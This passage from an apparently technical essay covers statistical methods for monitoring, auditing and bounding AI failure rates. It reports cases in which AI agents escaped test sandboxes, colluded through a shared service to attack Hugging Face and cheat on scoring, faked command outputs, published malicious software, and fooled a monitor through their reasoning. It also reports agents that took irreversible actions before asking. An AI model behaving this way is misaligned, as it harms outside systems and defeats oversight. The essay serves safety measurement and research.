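The experiments used one labeled and 15 unlabeled cases at each step. In the main comparisons, the allowed probability of a false alarm was 25%. The "risk too high" column gives the step at which the true average loss exceeded the tolerated level:

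| Task | Risk too high | Alarm with both kinds of data | Alarm with labeled data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with increasing noise | 600 | about 760 | about 800 |
| Language model answering harder questions | 280 | about 500 | about 530 |

Schirmer and colleagues' label-free monitor never raised an alarm during the experiment on the image task. In a separate check on the language model with no harmful shift, the false alarm rate stayed below the 15% target throughout.

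The AI labels shortened the delay by 20% on images and 12% on questions. Even so, the language model answered about 3,500 questions after its risk became too high and before the alarm. The alarm came earlier when a stronger model provided the labels, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 for a much smaller model.

The method helps less with rare failures. If the AI labeler never recognizes a kind of failure, only the true labels can reveal it. If one case in 16 gets a true label, the company would need 48 million uses to collect the 3.0 million clean labeled cases that bound the rate of that failure at one in a million.

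### Checking predictions of the next state

Sometimes the next observation can serve as the label. For example, a proof that a robot is safe may rely on a probabilistic model of how the robot's surroundings respond to its actions. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check such a model against each new observation while the system runs. In the paper, "alignment" refers to how well the model's predictions match reality, not to an AI system's goals.

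At each step, the model gives a probability for every possible next state. The monitor scores this prediction against the state that follows, and a confidence sequence tracks the average expected score. The monitor takes about 0.26 milliseconds per step, even with a million possible states. When it compared two models on standard test systems, it often identified the better one after a few hundred observations.

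The result covers only the model's past accuracy. An average score can also hide a rare but important mistake. Suppose a model assigns zero probability to a valve opening, but it opens once in a million steps. On a scale where the worst score is 2, this adds only two millionths to the average, far less than the width of a practical interval. Henzinger and colleagues therefore let users give more weight to important events, such as leaving a set of states that should be inescapable under the model. Even with this weighting, the company would learn of the mistake only when the valve opened.

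### Stopping an answer before it is finished

A monitor can act while a language model is still writing. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model, the verifier, to score after each step whether the answer is still safe or correct. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score falls below a threshold. Labeled examples determine the threshold, which limits the share of good answers that cause an alarm.

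The study compared this simple rule with monitors that use an e-process. On mathematics problems, the e-process monitors caught more wrong answers but took longer than the threshold monitors, which raised their alarms about halfway through an answer. False alarm rates generally stayed within their limits, but one e-process monitor exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on a weak model's answers. Ville's inequality still holds, but it assumes a fair game. The monitor had to estimate the probabilities for its bets from data, and errors in those estimates can make the game unfair.

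The results depended heavily on the verifier. One trained to detect harmful text as it appears helped the monitors catch almost all the harmful answers in its dataset. A general-purpose safety classifier, used on conversations where people had tried to provoke harmful answers, caught fewer than 80%. On the mathematics problems, monitors that allowed about 30% false alarms caught more than 90% of wrong answers with a specialized verifier, but only about 50% when they used the writing model's own confidence.

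This monitor limits the false-alarm rate per answer, whereas the earlier ones limit it over the whole deployment. At a billion answers a day, a 5% rate could cause up to 50 million false alarms daily. The guarantee also requires the labeled examples to come from the same distribution as the deployment data. Still, unlike an alarm based on past failures, one raised halfway through an answer can prevent harm. To bound the harm that remains, the company would also need to know the monitor's miss rate. For rare failures, that is as hard to measure as an AI judge's miss rate.

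### Random audits

A company can also get labels by having people review a random sample of past uses. If it knows the probability that each use was chosen, it can estimate the total number of failures by adding up 1 divided by that probability for each failure found.

Suppose a company has a million conversations and a classifier marks 10,000 of them as suspicious. Reviewers read a random 10% of the suspicious conversations and 0.1% of the rest, about 2,000 in all. They find three failures in the first group and one in the second. Each failure in the first group counts as ten and the one in the second counts as 1,000, so the estimated total is 1,030. Importance sampling uses the same weighting and has the same weakness, which is that one failure in the rarely reviewed group can change the estimate enormously.

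Every conversation must also have some chance of review, so reading only what users report or a classifier flags isn't enough.

Random audits need fewer assumptions than the other methods. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show how to apply their betting method to a fixed list of numbers read in random order. All the randomness comes from the order of reading, so it doesn't matter how the list was produced. The conversations behind the numbers can depend on each other, conditions can change, and attackers can write some of the requests. However, the conclusion applies only to the conversations on the list, not to future ones.

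The table shows how many randomly chosen conversations, out of a million, reviewers must read without finding a failure to reach each conclusion with 95% confidence:

| Conclusion | Conversations to read |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 failures | 3,000 |
| Fewer than 100 failures | 29,500 |
| Fewer than 10 failures | 259,000 |
| No failures | 950,000 |

Auditors can estimate the rate of common failures from a small sample of an agent's records, but ruling out even one failure requires reading almost all of them. The reviewers must also be able to recognize a failure, and the log must be complete. An agent that can delete its own records, or predict which ones the company will review, can hide its failures from the audit.

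Reviewing a log reveals harm only after it has happened. For actions such as deleting a database, the company could instead hold a random sample for approval before the agent can proceed. But if it holds 1% of actions and nothing else stops the rest, the agent's first catastrophic action has a 99% chance of going ahead without review.

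## What reported incidents show about test conditions and dependent failures

A bound from testing requires independent trials and testers who know which conditions they are sampling. Testers also usually assume that a failure during a test does no real harm. In 2026, security tests at OpenAI and Anthropic violated all three assumptions.

### Two sets of tests that reached real systems

In July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to have no access to the internet or to other agents. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), using about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents found they could leave each other messages through a shared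 software service. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the agents broke into parts of its systems. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test scored their answers so they could cheat.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outsiders' systems. The instructions for the exercises said the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased, because it had discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real.

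### How many independent trials 1,200 agents are worth

If n trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the variance of the measured rate is p(1 − p)/n. If every pair of trials has correlation ρ, the variance is

[p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

To get the same variance from independent trials, testers would need only this many:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This number is the effective sample size. For 1,200 agents it falls quickly as the correlation rises:

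| Correlation ρ | Independent trials that 1,200 agents are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 |
| 0.001 | 546 |
| 0.01 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

Adding agents helps little, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ.

A correlation of 0.5 is illustrative but plausible. Suppose a rare event, such as the discovery of a shared message board, puts a whole batch of agents at risk, and a fraction q of the batch then fails. If no agent fails in any other batch, the correlation ρ is almost exactly q. About 58% of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been active there for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined.

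However, these agents had already found the board, which most agents never did. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents in all, the 700 attackers were 2.3% of them. With a ρ of 2.3%, the 30,000 agents would give about as much information as 43 independent trials.

Dependence also makes a test with no failures less informative. Suppose one batch in 1,000 has an event that makes every agent in it fail, so each agent's failure rate is one in 1,000. A test of 1,200 agents would have a 30% chance of producing no failures if the agents failed independently, but a 99.9% chance if they were all in one such batch. Testers should therefore count batches instead of agents. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes 3,000 batches of 1,200 without a failure, or 3.6 million agents.

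OpenAI has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This makes it harder for agents to influence each other, but trials can be dependent even when agents don't communicate. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model attacked the same real company in four separate runs of the same exercise. The company had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. Those four runs provide little more evidence than a single run would about how the model would behave in a different exercise.

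The agents at OpenAI also interfered with the evidence. METR found fake command outputs in at least 96 of the transcripts it examined, or about 7%. All of them were small, obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI's technical report says that no attempt OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. If agents can alter the record of a trial, a record that shows no failure is weaker evidence that the trial went well.

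### When a test carries the risks of deployment

Both companies ran these tests without their usual safeguards against hacking, to see what the models could do. Testing without those safeguards can be more dangerous than ordinary use. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the exercise.

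Tests for very rare failures need reliable containment even if the failure rate is low. Showing with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below p takes about 3/p tests with no failures, and a model that fails at rate p would fail about three times on average in that many tests. If containment is broken in one test out of 1,000, independently of the model's behavior, the expected number of uncontained failures is 0.003. This number is the same whether p is one in a thousand or one in a billion, because a lower p requires proportionally more tests.

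Even 0.003 may be too high for a catastrophe, so the testers need a bound on containment failures before they start, and they can't get one by assuming the setup works. One mistake can also affect every test that uses the same setup, and the same outside partner built all the evaluations in Anthropic's four incidents.

### A condition that nobody had listed

Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. Results from other tests, however good, gave no bound on failures under those conditions.

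Once testers know about a condition, they can recreate it and estimate

failure rate from this condition = how often the condition occurs × how often the model fails when it does

Anthropic estimated the second factor with simulated exercises with no permitted solution. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks these rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly stated that at least part of the situation was fake.

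How often such conditions occur is unknown. A model that fails 82% of the time under them would average 0.82 failures per million tasks if they occur in one task out of a million, and 820 if they occur in one out of 1,000.

Impossible tasks also played a large part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 898 ExploitGym exercises, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. A test with only solvable exercises would probably have revealed much less of this behavior.

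Such tasks also arise outside security testing. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run in May needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the shared service asking whether another agent could upload it. A broken link or a missing file could put a customer's agent in the same situation.

### Layers that fail together

Developers often combine several safeguards, none of which is reliable enough alone. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the ten add no protection.

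Even a weak correlation matters. If two layers each miss a fraction p of dangerous actions, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two layers each miss one action in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same action one time in a million. If their misses have a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, both will miss about one action in 10,000, a rate about 100 times as high.

Butler and Finelli raised this objection to multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs. If their three voting programs each fail once in a million runs and run once a second for an hour, the chance that the majority is ever wrong is about one in 100 million, assuming the failures are independent. Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

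Ordinary testing can't show which figure is closer to the truth. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, a given pair will fail together once in ten billion hours. If the pair actually fails together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years still has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Experiments can therefore disprove independence when shared failures are common, but they can't confirm it at the failure rates a life-critical system requires.

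Dung and Mai check seven methods of making AI systems safe against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a model pretending to be aligned during training, to see which weaknesses the methods share. Three easy-to-adopt methods, which train a model on human ratings, on ratings from another AI, or on labels from a weaker model, share almost all their weaknesses because they rely on the same training process. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model generalizes from its safety training in a dangerous way.

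The comparison is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It includes no estimates of correlations, and two methods that are both weak under some condition may still fail on different occasions. It also leaves out monitoring, which Dung and Mai consider a promising addition because it works so differently from training.

Anthropic's investigation provides a real example of a shared failure. The company checked whether two of its existing safeguards would have caught three of the incidents. One is a classifier that can block an action before the model takes it, and the other is a monitor that reviews transcripts afterward, including the model's written reasoning.

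| Model | Actions the classifier would have blocked | Would the monitor have flagged the incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably not |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Yes |
| Internal research model | 7% | Yes, but only because the model noticed and described the harm |

The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. The biased reasoning that accompanied the harmful actions also made the monitor much less effective at catching them.

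### Why layers still help

The same results support using several layers. The monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, but the classifier would have blocked most of that model's actions. In the research model's incident, the classifier would have blocked few actions, and the monitor would have flagged the incident, though too late to prevent the harm. Three incidents are too few to estimate a correlation, but they show that the two safeguards don't always fail together.

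The share of dangerous actions that every layer misses can't exceed the best layer's miss rate, however correlated the layers' misses are. Adding a layer therefore can't increase this share unless it weakens the others, for example by making reviewers less careful.

To claim more than this, testers have to measure how often the second layer catches dangerous actions that the first one misses. Suppose the first layer misses one dangerous action in 100. The testers need about 2,900 dangerous actions to collect 29 that it misses. If the second layer catches all 29, they can state with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of such actions, so both layers together miss fewer than about one in 1,000. Testing the two layers as a single system would take about 3,000 dangerous actions to support the same claim, so measuring them separately saves almost no testing. The two layers may still protect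 much better than testers can prove.

OpenAI argues that each security goal needs more than one independent control, so that an attacking group of agents would have to get past several at once. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, staff use and public release. These include training without live internet access and a system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

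### Why incident reports don't give a failure rate

One incident can disprove the claim that agents in separate environments can't affect each other. To estimate how often they will, testers also need to know how many times an incident could have occurred and did not.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. It found three incidents, which involved six runs. In August it found a fourth incident, a single run, in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents, with seven runs in total, but no others of similar or greater severity. That is about one run per 23,500 transcripts in the first search and one per 69 million in the larger one. Neither figure is a failure rate for any particular use of the models,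 because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the transcripts combined an open connection with an exercise that had no permitted solution.

The count of incidents may also be too low, since the wider search could have missed some just as the first one did.

OpenAI calls the events behind the Hugging Face attack a "rare and unexpected confluence", but its report gives no rate for such events. The report also describes agents exchanging messages through the shared service in May and gaining administrator access to it in June. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced the activity to the agents' message board but did not stop the test. A company that recorded and counted these near misses could have learned before the July attack that the danger was growing.

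Disclosure is also selective. OpenAI chose the dates that METR investigated and could remove nonpublic information from its report. The agreed scope did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that a concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its choices in drafting the report.

A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will also tend to report more incidents than one that doesn't look, so a longer list doesn't mean its models are more dangerous. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. To calculate a failure rate from such a log, companies would also have to record how many tasks their agents attempted and under what conditions.

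## Learning to avoid irreversible mistakes by asking for help

Testing and monitoring measure how often a system fails. Learning theory can also guarantee, by proof, that an algorithm will make few serious mistakes while it learns. Most of these proofs bound regret, and most assume that the learner can recover from any mistake.

### Traps

In an ordinary guarantee, regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step approaches zero. A learner can achieve this by trying every action, because an early mistake adds only a limited amount of regret and its effect on the average shrinks with more steps.

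This reasoning fails if a mistake changes what is possible afterwards. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once entered, makes regret grow in proportion to time. In the simplest example, action A earns a reward of 1 at every step, while a single use of action B leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second environment is the same with A and B swapped. A learner that starts with A 70% of the time has a 30% chance of permanent loss in the first environment and a 70% chance in the second. No strategy gets the chance below 50% in both, because the learner can only find out which action leads to the trap by trying one.

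Theorists usually avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes through the assumptions they make or the measure they use. Some assume that the learner can reach every state from every other, or that the environment resets after each episode. Others compare the learner only with the best it could do from its current state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a learner that has fallen into a trap performs perfectly by that measure, because every action there is equally useless.

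### Average risk and total risk

A small constant risk adds up over many steps, but even a learner that keeps improving can be almost certain to fail. Suppose its risk of catastrophe at step t is 0.01/√t:

| Steps | Average risk per step | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 14% |
| 1 million | 0.002% | 2 in a billion |

This learner succeeds by the ordinary standard because its average risk per step approaches zero. But its total risk grows without limit, roughly as 0.02√T after T steps, and its chance of survival approaches zero.

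To avoid catastrophe, the total risk over a whole deployment has to approach zero as the planned number of steps, T, increases. Within a single deployment, the running total of risk never goes down. But the algorithm knows T in advance, so an agent that expects to take a million steps can be more cautious from the start than one that expects to take 1,000.

### A learner with a mentor

Plaut and colleagues built their 2024 model around this goal. At each step, the agent sees a situation x and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if the agent takes action y, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through the whole deployment, even if the risks at different steps are related. The regret is

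(product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs)

If the mentor would have a 99.9% chance of getting through and the agent has a 99% chance, the regret is 0.009.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's choices, so it needs some way to apply a choice from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption local generalization:

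|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, n numbers describe each situation, and L is a constant. If L is 1 and two situations are 0.01 apart, taking the mentor's action for one situation in the other changes the risk by at most one percentage point. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also safe for a similar 3.1 mm spot.

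### Why asking occasionally can fail

Even with this assumption, the problem is unsolvable in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's rate of asking for help approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid. This holds even if the situations are i.i.d. and the agent knows L and every situation in advance.

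The proof represents each situation as a point on a line from 0 to 1 and cuts the line into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, with the highest risk in the middle of the section. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent work out which is safe in the next, so it has to guess in every section where it has never asked for help.

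With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and an L of 1, no wrong action carries a risk above 1 in 20,000. But at least 9,000 sections contain no question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. The risks of its actions add up to about 11, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

With as many sections as steps, each mistake would reduce the chance of survival so little that even an agent that was always wrong would have about a 60% chance of surviving. With fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask about every section. But if the rate of asking approaches zero, the agent will always fail for some number of sections in between.

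### When the agent can learn the mentor's policy

In that proof, the mentor's policy could be any pattern of safe actions across the sections. The second result restricts the mentor to a class of policies that the agent knows and can learn. Theorists measure how hard a class is to learn in two ways, which are easiest to define for yes-or-no decisions:

- The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers.
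- The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner by choosing each situation in response to the learner's earlier answers.

The class of policies that block every payment above some limit has VC dimension 1, because no policy in it blocks a small payment and allows a larger one. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite if amounts can take any value, because an adversary can always pick an amount in the middle of the range where the limit could still lie.

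The theorem requires either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and smoothed inputs. Inputs are smoothed if the adversary chooses a distribution of situations instead of an exact situation, and no situation is more than 1/σ times as likely under that distribution as under uniform sampling. An attacker who sends one exact trigger would violate this limit on the density ratio.

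Under either condition, both the total regret and the rate of asking approach zero as T grows. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Replace the class of policies with a finite list that approximates it, and give every policy on the list the same weight.
2. At each step, ask the mentor with a small fixed probability. After each of these questions, reduce the weight of every policy that disagreed with the mentor.
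3. Otherwise, pick a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
4. Find the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor chose that action. If it is too far away, ask the mentor and record the answer. If it is close enough, take the action.

The regret is at most the number of mistakes times the loss from each one. The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check limits the loss from each. When the agent takes a wrong action, the mentor has already chosen the same action in a similar situation, so by local generalization the action adds little risk.

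With one feature, a million steps and an L of 1, the algorithm's distance limit is 0.0001. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of about 1%. It asks about 100,000 questions at random and at most about 10,000 more in unfamiliar situations.

These numbers get much worse as the number of features, n, rises. The regret bound shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on the rate of asking as T^(−1/(4n+2)):

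| Features | Regret after a million steps | Share of steps with a question | Steps until that share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% | 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 10⁸⁴ |

The table again leaves out constants and logarithms, and including them would make most of these figures worse. An actual agent might need far fewer questions than the bound allows. But for an environment as complex as a conversation or a street, the theorem shows only that learning safely is possible in principle.

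### When actions change later situations

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations. But a real agent's mistake can lead it somewhere the mentor would never have gone, as with the driving system that learned by imitation. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues therefore let the agent and the mentor act separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards. If the mentor avoids a trap and the agent falls into it on the first step, the agent's regret includes the reward it loses on every later step.

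The paper assumes that local generalization also applies to what happens next. If the agent uses the mentor's action from a similar situation, the probability of any event at the next step changes by at most L times the distance between the two situations. The proof adds up these differences. If they total 1%, the agent's chance of being in any given set of states, such as those in which the machine still works, is at most one percentage point below the mentor's at every step. The agent's average reward is then at most about 1% of the maximum below the mentor's.

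The same algorithm therefore earns nearly as much reward as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. This holds without resets and with infinitely many possible states. The bounds on total regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is barely slower than T when there are many features.

### Kosoy's adviser

Kosoy had earlier proved a guarantee for environments with traps, using Bayesian reasoning instead of distances. The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how an adviser behaves in it. The adviser must never enter a trap and must choose the best action with at least some small probability. An adviser who picks at random among safe actions can qualify, so the agent can perform much better than its adviser. Plaut and colleagues, by contrast, guarantee only that the agent's performance approaches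 the mentor's.

The agent regularly picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan under it. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser could take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser never enters traps. If not, the agent lets the adviser act and learns from what happens. The agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, so there is some risk that it discards the true one.

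Kosoy's agent discounts later rewards, so it has an effective planning horizon of H steps. Its average regret shrinks as H^(−1/4), and the number of times it needs the adviser grows only as H^(1/4). Over a horizon of 100 million steps, these factors are 0.01 and 100. However, the regret bound also grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, this multiplies the bound by 1,000, and the horizon would have to be about 10²⁰ steps to bring the combined factor back to 0.01. The result also requires finite numbers of states and actions. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also relies on a mentor.

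### How good and how available the mentor must be

A guarantee relative to the mentor is only as good as the mentor. A mentor who causes a catastrophe in one decision out of 100,000 has a 0.005% chance of getting through a million steps without one. An agent that was certain to cause a catastrophe would then have a regret of just 0.00005. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI in applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

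The mentor must also have time to answer. In the one-feature example, 100,000 questions at a minute each would take about 1,700 hours, most of a working year. The theorems assume that each answer arrives before the agent has to act. A person could answer in time to stop a bank transfer, but not a car about to crash.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent without a mentor. At each step, it can follow an existing policy or do nothing. Doing nothing earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but could lose any amount. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar.

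They prove that the agent has to be cautious from the first step, because an agent that always acts on its first step can have infinite expected regret if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. But caution can't help if every situation is far from familiar, since trying the policy even once might be disastrous and never trying it might forgo a good policy for the whole deployment. Between these extremes, with i.i.d. situations from a fixed distribution, their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations and stops wherever the evidence shows that acting is harmful. Its average regret approaches zero, although the bound again grows exponentially with the number of features.

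This solution works only if the agent can safely do nothing. An agent that hasn't yet started a bank transfer can, but a surgical robot in the middle of an operation may not be able to.

### Whether similar situations are equally safe

Local generalization fails if a small change in a situation makes a large difference to the danger. For example, two payment requests may differ by one digit of a reference number, yet only one contains a hidden trigger. Plaut and colleagues argue that a good description would place such situations far apart. They add that the agent needs only the distance from each new situation to the recorded ones, not the description itself. Measuring that distance correctly amounts to perfectly detecting unfamiliar situations, which they call a major open problem. Without local generalization, their guarantee is impossible even with a finite VC dimension and smoothed inputs.

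Safe behavior may also be harder to transfer between tasks than competent behavior. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor et al., 2026) analyzes a standard control problem in which the goal varies from task to task. It proves that, in many cases, the best controller changes more sharply with the goal if it must also withstand worst-case disturbances. Under some conditions, the difference can be arbitrarily large.

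In their experiments, a simulated quadcopter and a language model managing customer records learned by imitating either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but on new tasks the agents imitated the safe teacher much less accurately than the other. This evidence about local generalization is indirect, because local generalization concerns the risk of reusing an action, not how a controller depends on its goal. If L is larger for the same reason, the regret bound rises in proportion.

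### Whether language models ask before acting

Language model agents decide whether to ask for help using judgment acquired in training rather than these algorithms, and they often decide too late. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) explains that timing matters because an early irreversible action limits every later correction, and an unchecked assumption at one step becomes the basis for the next.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair, but refuse or ask about the other because of a single changed detail, such as a missing value or conflicting evidence. On average, the models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should carry out and 59% of those where they should refuse or ask. The best model got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

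Some failures were harmless because the agent stopped, though it didn't explain why. In others, it acted first and noticed the problem afterwards. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to send $5 million, and only an insufficient balance in the simulated account stopped them. The models were no more reliable at holding back on tasks that would change something than on simple requests for information.

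In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already given the agent that information, so detecting the danger was often not the obstacle. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues always asks for help when its check fails, but these models could receive the warning and continue anyway.

Models also miss many chances to ask for information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), each task lacked three to five pieces of information that the agent could get only by asking a simulated person. Four models solved 86% to 91% of database tasks within three attempts when given all the information, but 5% to 39% when they had to decide what to ask. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, asked about 61% of the missing pieces, and GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14%. Training a smaller model to ask relevant questions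 improved both its questions and its success rate, including on a type of task it hadn't trained on.

A simpler remedy is to tell agents when to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 144 simulated scenarios with risky, incomplete instructions. Telling the models they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

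The effect varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks under the stricter instruction, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its score fell slightly. Another language model assigned all the scores. The scenarios were chosen to be dangerous, so the results don't show how often these agents would quit ordinary work. Even Claude 4 Sonnet's improved score was well below the maximum of 3, whereas the theorems require the total risk over a whole deployment to approach the mentor's.

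## Acting on the most pessimistic plausible world model

The learner designed by Plaut and colleagues asks for help when a situation is too far from any it has seen, so it needs a reliable measure of distance. An agent can avoid needing this measure by keeping many world models, each a hypothesis about how likely different outcomes are after each action. It judges an action by the worst prediction among the models that are still plausible.

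Suppose an agent is deciding whether to run a new cleanup script on a company's servers, and three world models fit its records so far. A model's posterior weight is its probability given those records.

| World model | Posterior weight | Probability that the script destroys data |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 29% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

The weighted average of the three predictions is just under 1%. If C is correct, that average is about 60 times too low. An agent that acts on the most pessimistic prediction will use 60% and leave the script alone. But if it ignores every model with a weight below 2%, it will drop C and use 1%. The method is safe only if the cutoff is low enough to keep the true model.

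### Why the true model stays plausible

After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the observation's probability under that model, then divides by the weighted average of that probability across all the models. If the true model has weight w, the observation x has probability p(x) under it, and the weighted average is m(x), then the true model's new weight is w × p(x)/m(x).

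A run of unlikely observations can make the true model look bad, but there is a limit to how often this happens. Consider 1 divided by the true model's weight, which grows as the weight shrinks. Since observations really do occur with probability p(x), its expected value after the next observation is

Σ p(x) × m(x) / (w × p(x)) = Σ m(x) / w = 1/w

On average, the inverse of the true model's weight after an observation equals its value before the observation. For example, suppose the true model and one rival each have a weight of one half, so the inverse weight is 2. An alarm has a 10% chance of sounding under the true model and a 90% chance under the rival. If the alarm sounds, the true model's weight drops to 0.1 and the inverse rises to 10. If it doesn't, the weight rises to 0.9 and the inverse falls to about 1.11. The expected inverse under the true model is therefore 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 ×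 1.11, which is still 2 after rounding.

The inverse weight therefore behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair game, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true model never falls below δ times its prior weight. If the prior weight is 1% and δ is 5%, the posterior weight has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.05%.

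This holds at every step at once, and the observations don't have to be independent, so it applies to an agent whose own actions affect what it sees. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) show in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that the floor can't be raised much. In their example, one possible first observation has probability δ under the true model and is certain under its only rival, and after that the two models make identical predictions. If the true model has a prior weight of 1% and δ is 5%, there is a 5% chance that its weight drops to 0.0505% at the first step and stays there.

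### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use this result to design an idealized agent for environments that may contain traps. The agent has a mentor and a list of world models, which can be infinite. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the world models by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until they hold more than a fraction β of the total.
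2. For each possible plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of these models. It chooses the plan for which this worst case is best.
3. It estimates what the mentor could achieve. To do this, it randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor, according to their posterior weights, and calculates the expected reward of that mentor in that world.
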